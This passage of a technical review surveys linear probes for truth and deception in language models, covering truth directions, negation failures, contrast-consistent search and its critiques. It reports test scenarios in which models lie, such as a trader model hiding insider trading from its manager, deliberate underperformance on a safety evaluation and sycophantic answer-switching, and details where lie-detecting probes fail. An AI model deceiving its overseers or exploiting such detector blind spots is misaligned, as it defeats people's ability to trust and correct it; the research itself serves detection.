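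As a control, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on 10,000 passages that ended in either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely. These probes did well on some datasets but worse than chance on others, especially where true statements tend to be improbable. Plausibility alone therefore cannot explain the transfer of probes trained on true and false statements. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they can't separate "true" from "commonly believed", because the statements were all uncontroversial.

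They also tested whether the model uses the direction. They showed it two labelled translations and a third without a label, and asked whether the third was true. When it was false, they added θ to the activations at the end of the statement, with θ scaled so that the probe would score the average false statement like the average true one. If D is the average probability of the answer TRUE minus that of FALSE, the effect is

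effect = (D for shifted false statements − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

An effect of 0 means the shift changed nothing, and 1 means the model called false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. The opposite effect was measured in the same way, by subtracting θ from true statements.

| Training statements | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
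|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities, plain and negated | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities, plain and negated | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

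In the 13B model, the difference of means changed the answers far more than logistic regression did, although the two classified the translations about equally well. This fits the two-dimensional example, in which the best direction for sorting statements isn't the direction in which they shift when their truth changes. The gap between the two methods' effects on the answers was much smaller in the 70B model.

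The last row weakens the evidence from this experiment. A direction fitted to likely and unlikely text is generally a poor guide to truth, yet shifting along it still made the model treat many false statements as true. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this happened because true translations also tend to be probable (the correlation is 0.95). Negated statements, for which the correlation is negative, would have been a better test.

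### Why some probes fail on the word "not"

In earlier work, Levinstein and Herrmann had taken probes that Azaria and Mitchell trained on affirmative statements and tried them on the same statements with "not" inserted. The probes failed. Bürger and colleagues explain this with two directions. The general truth direction, t_G, points from false to true for every statement. The polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, does the same for affirmative statements but runs the opposite way for negated ones. They model an activation as

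activation ≈ topic average + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

where τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one.

In a training set of affirmative statements, p is always 1, so the two directions always appear together. A difference-of-means probe learns their sum, t_G + t_P. A true negated statement, however, lies at t_G − t_P from its topic average, so the probe gives it the score

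(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

If t_G is longer than t_P, the probe also works on negated statements. If the two are equally long, it can't separate true negated statements from false ones, and if t_P is longer, it ranks the false ones above the true ones.

The two directions can be separated by including negated statements in the training set. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) describes a simple way to do this: compute one difference of means for affirmative statements and another for negated ones, then add them to get the general direction, t_G, and subtract them to get the polarity-sensitive direction, t_P. Bürger and colleagues instead fitted both directions at once by least squares on five topics and tested them on a sixth. The general direction classified both affirmative and negated statements accurately. The polarity-sensitive direction did well on affirmative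 statements but got nearly every negated one wrong, as expected from the two-direction model.

They then built a lie detector that combines the score along t_G with a separate measure of whether the statement is negated. On new topics it was 94% accurate, about the same as logistic regression trained on the same mix of statements. On "and" and "or" statements, which neither method was trained on, it scored 75% and logistic regression scored 70%. Its clearest advantage was on lies that Llama 3 told in role-play. In one scenario, the model plays an estate agent who must sell a house with termites and tells the buyer that it knows of no bug problem. Across all the scenarios, the detector correctly classified 95% of 104 replies (49 clear lies and 55 clear truths), against 79% for logistic regression. The stated margin of ±2 points covers only variation between training samples. It doesn't include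 the uncertainty from testing on so few replies, which came from just 26 scenarios, each with one version that gave the model a reason to lie and one that didn't.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* shows that the balance between t_G and t_P changes from layer to layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes fitted on plain city statements ranked other plain city statements almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. But from layer 4 to layer 10, the same probes ranked negated statements backwards, with an AUROC near 0. In the middle layers they ranked both kinds well. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation and t_G for about 10%. At layer 12, the layer that Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 33%, and in later layers t_G accounted for more than t_P. The two-dimensional picture therefore seems to describe a stage in the model's processing.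 A researcher who chose a layer by its score on plain facts could easily pick one where the probe ranks negated facts backwards.

Larger models seem to represent truth more consistently across types of statement. Marks and Tegmark found that true and false statements separated in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons in their 13B model, but in the same direction in the 70B one. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that the affirmative and general directions come closer together as models become more capable.

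Probes also fail when judging a statement takes more steps. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list. On lists of five cities, a probe trained on lists of two had an AUROC of 0.57, while one trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. With two cities the model can check both, but with a longer list it has to keep count. Performance declined similarly on arithmetic, from one operation to three. The study did not test whether the models could answer these questions, so some of the failures may come from the models' lack of knowledge rather than a fault in the probe.

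When the researchers put "Is the following correct?" before statements about cities, the best truth direction became almost perpendicular to the one for the bare statements. The question also helped some probes transfer. Probes trained on two-step arithmetic transferred poorly to simple facts without the question, but ranked those facts with an average AUROC of 0.96 under three different wordings of it.

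### One truth direction or many

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of truths on Llama-3.3-70B. Their statements were true by definition, as facts about the world, by logic, within a work of fiction, or as common moral judgments. A probe trained on any one of these five kinds worked well on the others and on several existing tests of deception.

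Two kinds of lying were much harder to detect. For the first, Ying and colleagues asked the model science and mathematics questions, then repeated them in prompts where the user claimed expertise and stated an answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted the new answer as a sycophantic lie. For the second, they told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user then expects false statements, so they counted true statements as lies. They call this expectation-inverted lying. Probes trained on the five kinds of truth had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on either kind of lying.

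In the reverse test, a probe trained on expectation-inverted lying scored an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth. Since this training set labels true statements as lies, a probe that had learned only literal truth would have ranked ordinary statements almost completely backwards, with an AUROC near 0. The actual ranking was only partly backwards, so the probe had apparently learned something else as well.

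A probe trained on all the domains together did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that directions of different generality coexist, and that failed transfer doesn't prove that no general direction exists. To separate these directions, they fitted a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the activations, fitted another probe on what was left, and repeated the process. Each of the first five directions worked across the domains. The first had accuracies from 85% on logical statements to 100% on concealed insider trading. After removing the general directions, they still found directions that worked almost perfectly in a single domain and near chance in the others. Bürger and colleagues had seen a hint of this when true and false city statements remained separable after they removed both t_G and t_P.

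The general direction may still be a combination of narrower ones. Suppose one feature tracks truth only in arithmetic and another only in geography. Their sum would separate true from false statements in both subjects, even if the model had no single representation of truth. An experiment by Ying and colleagues gives some support to this possibility. On about 1,000 factual questions, shifting the smaller Llama-3.1-8B along most of the domain-specific directions made correct answers slightly more likely relative to wrong ones, while shifting it along the general direction made them slightly less likely. The average changes were only +0.05 and −0.07 in log probability, or roughly 5% and 7% in relative terms, so the experiment doesn't settle the question.

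Ying and colleagues could explain most of the pattern of transfer geometrically. The activations have 8,192 dimensions but vary mainly along fewer than 100 of them. The ordinary angle between two probes accounted for 56% of the variation in transfer scores, but the angle accounted for 98% when they gave more weight to the dimensions that vary most. This explains why a probe transfers or doesn't, but a developer can't use it to predict whether a probe will work on a new kind of lie, because computing the angle requires a probe already trained on that kind.

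Chat training appears to make sycophancy harder to detect. In the 70B model, probes fitted on four of the five kinds of truth (all but moral judgments) had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies before chat training and 0.62 after it. This is a problem for eliciting latent knowledge, because telling users what they want to hear is one of the main ways trained assistants depart from what they know. A general direction found with labels from every domain shows that the information is present, but not that anyone could have found the direction without labelled examples of the kind of lie in question.

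Researchers already use truth directions as measuring instruments, so these limits matter in practice. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 on documents that described the users of AI as mostly helpful, exploitative or driven by some other motive. They then scored each copy with a direction fitted on the original model, using statements about cities and Spanish words and the negations of those statements. In every copy, the account of users it was trained on scored as more true than the rival accounts, and this held when they negated the claims. The negation check is important because the training also made those claims more familiar. Still, the test assumes that a direction fitted on facts about things like cities also works for claims about human motives. A better check would use models whose hidden knowledge researchers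 already know, such as the ones trained for Alice and Bob.

### Detecting strategic deception

A model can deceive without stating a plain falsehood, so Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research (2025) trained probes on the intention to deceive. According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), the method pairs the same simple factual sentence with two instructions, one to act as an honest person and one to act as a deceptive person. The probe learns to tell from the activations which instruction preceded the sentence. Natarajan and colleagues leave out the last five tokens of the response in their version, so the probe is trained on "The blue whale is the" without the ending and can't learn from whether the sentence is true.

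Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their probes on Llama-3.3-70B in more realistic situations. In one, the model works as a stock trader, uses an illegal tip and then tells its manager that it relied on market analysis. In another, it deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation. The probes separated deceptive from honest responses with an AUROC above 0.96. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), the team's logistic regression probes did better than difference-of-means probes and probes on features from sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many simpler components. The probes sometimes flagged completely honest responses, and later tests found that they often flag fiction and role-play.

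Natarajan and colleagues applied the same method to a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, and ten deception datasets. The average AUROC was 0.69. It was 0.98 on a game in which the prompt tells the model to lie, but only 0.37 on a dataset in which the model is under pressure to misstate a fact it knows. Probes trained on the test scenarios themselves reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, so the activations contained the information, but the original probes again failed to transfer.

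The choice of instructions explained about 71% of the differences in performance between probes, far more than the layer or the facts used in training. For example, instructions about lying under pressure raised the score on the pressure dataset from 0.37 to 0.70. When Natarajan and colleagues chose the best instruction for each dataset, the average rose to 0.80. This figure is optimistic because they used the test results to make the choice. The best single probe, which they chose using separate examples, averaged 0.72.

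Another approach looks for directions that distinguish types of character. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, had models answer questions as various honest and deceptive characters, such as a whistleblower or a spin doctor, and averaged the activations for each character. They reduced new activations to their positions along the three main directions in which the characters differed, and trained probes on those three numbers. For most pairs of deception datasets, these probes transferred better than probes trained on the full activations, though some did worse on the dataset they were trained on. The models were small, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and one test set had only 22 items.

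### Errors that stated confidence misses

Probes can also detect flaws in a model's reasoning that its answers don't reveal. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) wrote 500 arithmetic problems with two to four steps and replaced one of the earlier answers in the conversation with a wrong one. They made some errors small, such as adding one to the result, and others large, multiplying the result by ten. They then let the model continue and compared probes with six measures of uncertainty based on its output probabilities.

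Goel and colleagues tested five models, and in all of them probes detected the corrupted conversations with an AUROC above 0.98, while no output measure exceeded 0.70. Four of the models never expressed doubt in words. When required to give a confidence score, the models gave almost only extreme values, and their answers were wrong about equally often at either extreme. Probes trained on four types of error and tested on the fifth still scored above 0.91 every time, so they had not simply memorised what each error looked like.

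Among the corrupted conversations, however, the same probes could not predict which would end in a wrong answer that the model would otherwise have got right (AUROC between 0.47 and 0.53). These estimates are imprecise because the models solved fewer than a third of the problems even without an inserted error, leaving few cases in which the error could have changed the result. Even so, the probes detected errors with near-perfect accuracy but clearly could not reliably predict whether the final answer would be wrong. When Goel and colleagues had the model regenerate the corrupted step, the probe flagged an error much less often, but the answers did not improve by a similar amount. The model may represent the error without using that representation to produce its answer.

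Gekhman and colleagues measured hidden factual knowledge with a probe that identifies the right answer as well as the presence of a mistake. They trained the probe mostly on questions the model could already answer, pairing the model's correct answer with an incorrect one it had also generated. This teaches the probe to compare answers to the same question, and makes it likely that the model has the information needed to tell them apart.

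One question in the study was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine also called the B58. Google's Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo Buses" almost none, and it never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. When asked to judge the proposed answers one at a time, it gave both "Volvo Buses" and the incorrect "BMW Group" a 0.98 probability of being right. The probe gave "Volvo Buses" 0.47, "Volvo" 0.08 and every wrong answer less than that. It ranked the answers perfectly, but the usual threshold of 0.5 would have rejected them all.

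Asking the model to judge an answer worked better than the other output-based scores for every model and type of question. A different prompt can therefore elicit part of the knowledge missing from ordinary answers, and only the rest requires access to activations. That remaining knowledge has been of limited practical use so far. When Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to choose among 1,000 generated answers, average accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%. When they added the correct answer to the list wherever the model had failed to produce it, accuracy reached 32.0%, because the probe could often recognise correct answers that the model had not generated.

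## Contrast pairs and unsupervised search for a truth direction

The probes described so far learn from labels, which record what people think is true. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that doesn't use labels. It relies on the logical rule that a statement and its negation can't both be true, and one of them must be. They argued that few other features inside a model would satisfy this rule, so a direction in activation space that satisfies it should be related to truth. A method that works without labels could be used on questions nobody can answer, and it might avoid producing a probe that gives the answer a human labeller would give.

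### Making and normalizing contrast pairs

A contrast pair is two texts that are identical except for one opposed element. A researcher can turn the question "Are cats mammals?" into the pair "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One text is true and the other is false, and the researcher doesn't need to know which. For a film review, one text might end by calling the review positive and the other by calling it negative. The researcher runs both texts through the model and records the activation of the final token in each, written x⁺ for the "Yes" text and x⁻ for the "No" text.

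The two activations differ partly because one text is true and the other false, but also because they end in different words. The difference in wording is usually much larger. Suppose activations had only two numbers, with the first depending on the final word and the second on truth:

| Text | Activation | After normalization |
|---|---|---|
| "Are cats mammals? Yes" (true) | (10, 1) | (0, 1) |
| "Are cats mammals? No" (false) | (−10, −1) | (0, −1) |
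| "Is 22 + 59 = 237? Yes" (false) | (10, −1) | (0, −1) |
| "Is 22 + 59 = 237? No" (true) | (−10, 1) | (0, 1) |

A probe that read the first number would classify every "Yes" text as true and every "No" text as false. It would satisfy the rule about negation perfectly, but its answer to every question would be yes. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues normalize the "Yes" and "No" activations separately. They subtract the "Yes" average, here (10, 0), from each "Yes" activation, and the "No" average, here (−10, 0), from each "No" activation. The activations then differ only by whether the text is true. Subtracting a single average over all four texts would have changed nothing, because that average is (0, 0).

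Normalization works only if the questions have a mixture of answers. If the right answer were always yes, the average "Yes" activation would be (10, 1), and subtracting it would remove the part that represents truth along with the part that represents the word. Burns and colleagues knew the answers in their datasets, so they could balance them. Researchers can't check the balance when nobody knows the answers, and a question such as whether a proposed plan is dangerous may have the same answer nearly every time.

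### The CCS loss

CCS trains a linear probe on the normalized activations, using the same sigmoid formula as a probe trained on labels. If p⁺ is the probability the probe gives to the "Yes" text and p⁻ the probability it gives to the "No" text, the loss for the pair is

loss = (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first part, the consistency term, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 for every text, so the loss also has a confidence term, the square of the smaller probability. This term is low only if the probe gives at least one of the two texts a low probability of being true. Training adjusts the probe to reduce the average loss over all pairs.

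| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

A probe that always outputs the same probability p has a loss of (2p − 1)² + p², or 5p² − 4p + 1. This loss is lowest at p = 0.4, where it equals 0.20, so a probe with a loss above 0.20 does worse than the best constant guess.

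The best constant is 0.4 rather than 0.5 because the confidence term rewards probabilities near 0 but not those near 1. The last two rows of the table are equally inconsistent, but the loss is 1.13 for calling both texts true and 0.50 for calling both false. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, see no reason for this bias. They replace the confidence term with the square of the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which gives both rows a loss of 0.50.

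CCS answers a question by averaging two estimates of the probability that the answer is yes, p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. The answer is yes if the average is above 0.5. When (p⁺, p⁻) is (0.9, 0.1), the average is 0.9. When it is (0.9, 0.8), the average is 0.55, so the answer is still yes even though the probe gives both texts a high probability of being true. A probe can therefore be accurate and have a very high loss.

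You also can't tell from the loss which answers are true. A probe that gives (0.1, 0.9) for the cats has the same loss of 0.01 as one that gives (0.9, 0.1). Burns and colleagues used the test labels to choose the more accurate of the two interpretations, but they also describe a way to choose without labels. If the probe puts two statements in opposite groups, one must be true and the other false. Joining them with "and" must then give a false statement, and joining them with "or" a true one. *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* (Bashkansky et al., 2023) uses such combined statements so that CCS needs no labels at any stage.

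### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested six models that are now very old. They used ten datasets, with tasks such as classifying the sentiment of a review, identifying the subject of a passage and choosing the more plausible ending of a story. Each dataset supplied up to 1,000 questions in about nine wordings, with 60% of the questions used for training and 40% for testing. They ran CCS ten times from random starting points and kept the run with the lowest loss.

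*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* compares CCS with zero-shot answers, where the model chooses the more probable label without seeing any worked examples. The paper calibrates these answers by moving the threshold until half of them fall on each side, the same kind of correction that helped the small logic model that always answered yes. Logistic regression on the contrast pairs, with labels, serves as an upper limit. The table gives average accuracies in percent. It leaves out the sixth model, T0, because T0's developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets.

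| Method | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated zero-shot | 64.3 | 76.3 | 56.0 | 58.8 | 80.4 | 67.2 |
| CCS | 62.1 | 78.5 | 61.7 | 71.5 | 82.1 | 71.2 |
| Top principal component | 65.7 | 77.0 | 60.8 | 68.3 | 78.8 | 70.1 |
| Logistic regression with labels | 79.8 | 86.1 | 78.1 | 84.6 | 89.8 | 83.7 |

Across five models, CCS was on average four points more accurate than the models' own answers, which was surprising for a method that uses neither labels nor outputs. But most of the gain came from T5. On the other four models the average gain was slightly under two points, and on RoBERTa CCS was less accurate than the model itself. CCS was also least accurate on GPT-J, the only one of the five that, like today's chat assistants, predicts the next token from the text before it.

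The accuracy of CCS also varied only about half as much from one wording of a question to another. Its probes transferred between tasks. Those trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy on other datasets, so they probably had not learned a quirk of a single dataset, such as which label is more often correct.

In the test closest to the problem of latent knowledge, Burns and colleagues put a series of absurd answers before each question, including one that placed the 1992 Olympics on the moon, to try to make the model answer falsely. The accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model may have had knowledge that it didn't state, but the effect was similar when the preceding answers were correct, so they may have confused the model rather than encouraged it to say false things. The absurd answers had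 little effect on most of the other models. UnifiedQA has an encoder, which reads the text, and a decoder, which writes the answer. CCS kept its accuracy on the encoder's activations, but its accuracy on the decoder's fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, almost as much as that of the model's answers.

Another experiment gives clearer evidence that CCS doesn't just copy the model's output. Burns and colleagues used a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in missing words, and placed the label in the middle of the text, so the output for the final token should contain little information about the label. On Amazon reviews, CCS was 93.7% accurate, compared with 71.6% for a method based on that output.

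### The first principal component

Burns and colleagues also tried taking the difference x⁺ − x⁻ for every pair and finding the top principal component of these differences, which is the direction along which they vary most. In the two-number example, the difference is (0, 2) for the cats and (0, −2) for the sum. The difference points towards truth when the right answer is yes and the opposite way when it is no. If truth is the main thing that separates the two halves of a pair, the differences vary most along the truth direction. The sign of each difference along that direction gives the answer.

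This method doesn't explicitly use the rule about negation, yet it averaged 70.1%, against 71.2% for CCS. Scott Emmons drew attention to the result in 2023. According to Farquhar and colleagues, he noted that the simpler method is 97–98% as effective as CCS, which suggests that most of the accuracy comes from the contrast pairs and little from the special loss. Guessing gives 50%, so a fairer comparison is 20.1 points above chance for the principal component and 21.2 for CCS, which is still a small gap.

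Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain why the two methods behave alike. For a direction θ of length 1, the principal component maximises the average of

(θ·x⁺ − θ·x⁻)² = (θ·x⁺)² + (θ·x⁻)² − 2(θ·x⁺)(θ·x⁻)

The two squares are large when the texts get extreme scores, which corresponds to confidence. The last term adds to the total when the two scores have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. Choosing the principal component therefore favors much the same properties as CCS.

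Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, separated the two terms of the CCS loss. They chose five datasets on which CCS was 87% to 100% accurate with Llama-2-7B, and trained probes with one term at a time. With only the confidence term, accuracy was still 81% to 100%. With only the consistency term, which contains the rule about negation, accuracy fell to between 60% and 70%. This is because a probe can easily be consistent along a direction in which the activations hardly vary, since it then gives every text a probability near 0.5. The confidence term pushes the probe towards directions with a lot of variation, and in these datasets truth was often one of them. CCS thus succeeds more because truth is prominent in the activations than because of the logic that motivated the method.

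Schouten and Bloem propose instead choosing the direction θ that makes the average product (θ·x⁺)(θ·x⁻) as negative as possible. This keeps only the last term of the expanded square, so variation shared by the two halves of a pair doesn't improve a direction's score. The problem can also be solved exactly, without the random starting points that make CCS unreliable. On one dataset of logical inferences, thirty runs of CCS had accuracies from 49% to 90%. The exact method scored 82% on that dataset, and its results were nearly identical to those of CCS wherever CCS was stable.

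The principal component also failed badly in some of their tests. On number comparisons, city statements and Amazon reviews, it was only 51% to 56% accurate when they read the activation at the full stop after the answer. CCS scored 92% to 98% on the same activations, and the exact method 93% to 99%. The truth direction was the second or fourth component rather than the first. Emmons's finding therefore holds for the average of the original tests but not for every dataset and token.

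### Random probes and twenty directions

Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, recommends comparing the accuracy of CCS with that of random probes rather than with a coin toss. He reran CCS on UnifiedQA and GPT-J, using only datasets on which a probe trained with labels was at least 90% accurate, and also tested untrained probes with random weights. On some of the easy datasets, the random probes averaged 75% accuracy. Part of the reason is the choice of sign, which turns an accuracy of 25% into 75%. But this could not produce such a high average unless many directions in these activations were at least loosely related to the right answer.

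In reply to Roger's experiments, Collin Burns agreed about the baseline but thought CCS was still far ahead, since going from 75% to 95% accuracy cuts errors to a fifth. He also doubted that random probes would do as well on most other models and datasets.

Roger then trained a series of CCS probes, each constrained to a direction at right angles to all the earlier ones. Twenty such probes trained on all the datasets together had similar accuracies, especially on UnifiedQA, where the first scored 92% and the next 91%. He concluded that CCS doesn't find a unique truth direction, and that it may be hard to work out which of the many candidates represents what the model believes.

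However, removing just one direction, the difference between the mean activations of the true and false texts, reduced both CCS and logistic regression to chance accuracy. To see how this can happen, suppose every true text has the activation (1, 1, 1) and every false one (−1, −1, −1). Each of the three numbers perfectly classifies the texts, so there are three good directions at right angles. But the true and false texts differ only along the direction (1, 1, 1), so removing it turns every activation into (0, 0, 0).

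Burns argued that the twenty probes may be versions of the same classifier, because many boundaries can separate two groups of points that lie far apart in a space with thousands of dimensions. He cared about whether the probes disagree about which statements are true, which Roger had not measured. Burns also took the result of removing the difference of means as a sign that there is only one truth-like feature. This second inference is weak, because others in the same discussion showed that removing the difference of means defeats linear classifiers on many kinds of data, including simple artificial points unrelated to language models.

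The CCS loss was also poor on held-out questions. It was sometimes above 0.20, the loss a probe would get by always answering 0.4. The probes had overfitted and often called both halves of a new pair true, or both false. Their accuracy stayed high because they usually gave the true half a slightly higher probability. Burns replied that accuracy matters more than loss, and that held-out data matter less for an unsupervised method because researchers can always add the questions they care about to the training set. But on questions nobody can answer, researchers would have only the training loss to go by, and because probes overfit so easily, a low loss would be weak evidence that the answers were right.

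Roger also found that adding "That's right!" after the answer made CCS on GPT-J much less accurate at the last layer, although logistic regression still worked. The extra words hurt CCS less eight layers earlier. This may be because the last layer mostly holds information useful for predicting the next token, and the truth of the earlier statement may no longer help with that after such a comment.

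### Any yes-or-no feature can reach the lowest loss

The original argument for CCS was that few features other than truth would have a low loss. Farquhar and colleagues prove that this is wrong. Let h be any rule that gives each question a 1 or a 0, even one unrelated to the answer, such as 1 if the question has an even number of letters and 0 if it has an odd number. Consider a probe that sets p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h.

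1. The two probabilities always add up to 1, so the consistency term is 0.
2. One of them is always 0, so the smaller one is 0, and the confidence term is 0 as well.
3. The loss is therefore 0. It can't be lower, because it is a sum of two squares.
4. The averaged prediction is (h + 1 − (1 − h)) / 2 = h, so the probe answers each question according to the rule.

With the rule about letters, the probe would answer yes to "Are bats birds?" because the question has 12 letters, and its output would be completely confident and perfectly consistent.

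A second theorem covers probes whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. Suppose a probe gives a pair the probabilities (0.9, 0.2). Subtracting each from 1 gives (0.1, 0.8). This changes the answer from yes to no, but the symmetrical version of the loss is 0.02 for both pairs. Making this change only for chosen questions can turn any probe into one that gives any desired set of answers with the same loss.

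Both theorems show only that such probes exist. A linear probe on a given model's activations may not be able to implement them, and training may not find them even if it can. In practice, what CCS finds depends on which features the model represents and how prominent they are. CCS may well find a direction for truth, but the loss is no reason to expect that it will. The same limitation applies to using consistency as a test. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal extend CCS to measure whether a model's representations of matched harmful and safe statements stay consistent when the meaning is reversed. A consistent result wouldn't establish that the representation is about truth, since many other features would be just as consistent.

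### "Banana", "Shed" and Alice's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues then checked whether this happens with real models. In their simplest experiment, they gave the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla film reviews in contrast pairs that ended in "positive" or "negative". They added "Banana" after half of the pairs, chosen at random, and "Shed" after the other half. CCS and the principal component both identified sentiment well on reviews without an added word, but their accuracy fell to 50% on reviews with one. The principal component instead sorted these reviews by the added word. So did many of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting points, and some did so with 100% accuracy.

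It may seem odd that CCS could learn this. Both halves of a pair end in the same word, so a probe that simply detected "Banana" would give both a probability of 1 and have a loss of 2. The probe has to detect a combination of the label and the word, as in the theorem:

| Review | Added word | p⁺ ("positive") | p⁻ ("negative") | Averaged prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | Banana | 1 | 0 | 1 |
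| Unfavourable | Banana | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Favourable | Shed | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Unfavourable | Shed | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A linear probe can do this if the model has a separate direction for the combination, and Laurito and colleagues cite evidence that models do represent such combinations. Ordinary normalization doesn't remove the combination, because half of the "positive" texts have "Banana" and half have "Shed". The combination therefore averages to zero among them, and subtracting their mean leaves it unchanged.

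In a second experiment, Farquhar and colleagues added an opinion to the prompt, which is more realistic than adding "Banana" because real texts often contain opinions. The prompt described Alice as an expert on film reviews whom everyone copies, then gave a randomly chosen opinion of the review as hers. The unsupervised probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than the sentiment of the review. Logistic regression with labels still found the sentiment, so that information was still present. With T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, the probes predicted Alice's opinion only when the prompt repeated it several times.

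Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may simply detect whether the label at the end matches the word Alice used, rather than how the model represents her beliefs. Their third experiment reduces this concern by leaving her opinion unstated. Alice answers some example questions about the topics of short texts, but gives wrong answers whenever the topic is a company, because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would give, while remaining fairly accurate on other topics. The principal component mostly gave the correct answer. The effect did not appear in T5-FLAN-XXL, and Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce it on three other models.

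A dataset can also contain a distracting feature that nobody added. In one dataset used by both Burns and colleagues and Schouten and Bloem, the task is to choose which of two events is the more plausible cause or effect of another. On Llama-2-7B, the strongest direction in the contrast pairs was only 53% accurate. When Schouten and Bloem looked at the examples with the most extreme scores, the direction seemed to separate unpleasant events from pleasant ones. In an example about a host serving dinner, "his guests went hungry" was at one end and "his guests were gracious" was at the other. The second-strongest direction was 70% accurate and probably reflected plausibility. This interpretation of the strongest direction rests on a few examples, but it shows how a researcher could get a confident, consistent probe for the wrong property from an ordinary dataset.

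### Normalizing within clusters

Laurito and colleagues try to remove distracting features before training the probe. They average the two activations of each pair. Truth shifts the two activations in opposite directions, so it should cancel out, while anything they share, such as the word "Banana", remains. A clustering algorithm then groups pairs with similar averages, ideally putting the "Banana" pairs in one group and the "Shed" pairs in another. Finally, they normalize the activations of the "positive" and "negative" texts separately within each group.

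Within the "Banana" group, every "positive" text has the same combination of label and word, so subtracting the group's average removes that combination. The sentiment of the reviews still varies within the group, so the difference between correct and incorrect labels remains.

On Mistral 7B, this greatly improved the accuracy of CCS in both experiments. The principal component improved only with the random words:

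| Experiment | Method | Ordinary normalization | Cluster normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Random words | Top principal component | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| Alice's opinion | Top principal component | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Logistic regression with labels reached 0.94 and 0.85 in the two experiments, so cluster normalization closed much of the gap but not all. The test also suited the method, since Laurito and colleagues assigned the words and opinions at random. If Alice were right about 90% of the reviews, nearly all of those in each group would have the same sentiment, and subtracting the group's average would also remove much of the truth signal. The method also assumes that the average of a pair contains no information about truth. Laurito and colleagues say this seems to hold in practice but needs more study.

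Even with cluster normalization, a probe may follow a character's knowledge instead of the model's own. Laurito and colleagues tested this with claims that people often get wrong. One prompt asked whether an answer was true. Another introduced a Professor Smith, who researches every claim carefully and avoids common myths. The principal component was 66% accurate with the plain prompt and 79% with the professor, and cluster normalization changed neither figure. Leaving out the professor but keeping the instructions to be careful also gave 79%, so the improvement doesn't depend on naming a character. Logistic regression scored 81% with all three prompts, so the information was available each time, but how much of it the unsupervised method found depended on the wording.

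Burns had hoped that a model would have only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them and pick out the one that represents the model's own view. Farquhar and colleagues think there will be many, because representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet. Any such set of beliefs can obey the rule that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values. Adding more rules of logic to the loss would exclude features like "Banana" and "Shed", but not a feature that tracks the beliefs of a person who reasons consistently.

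## Eliciting answers to questions nobody can label

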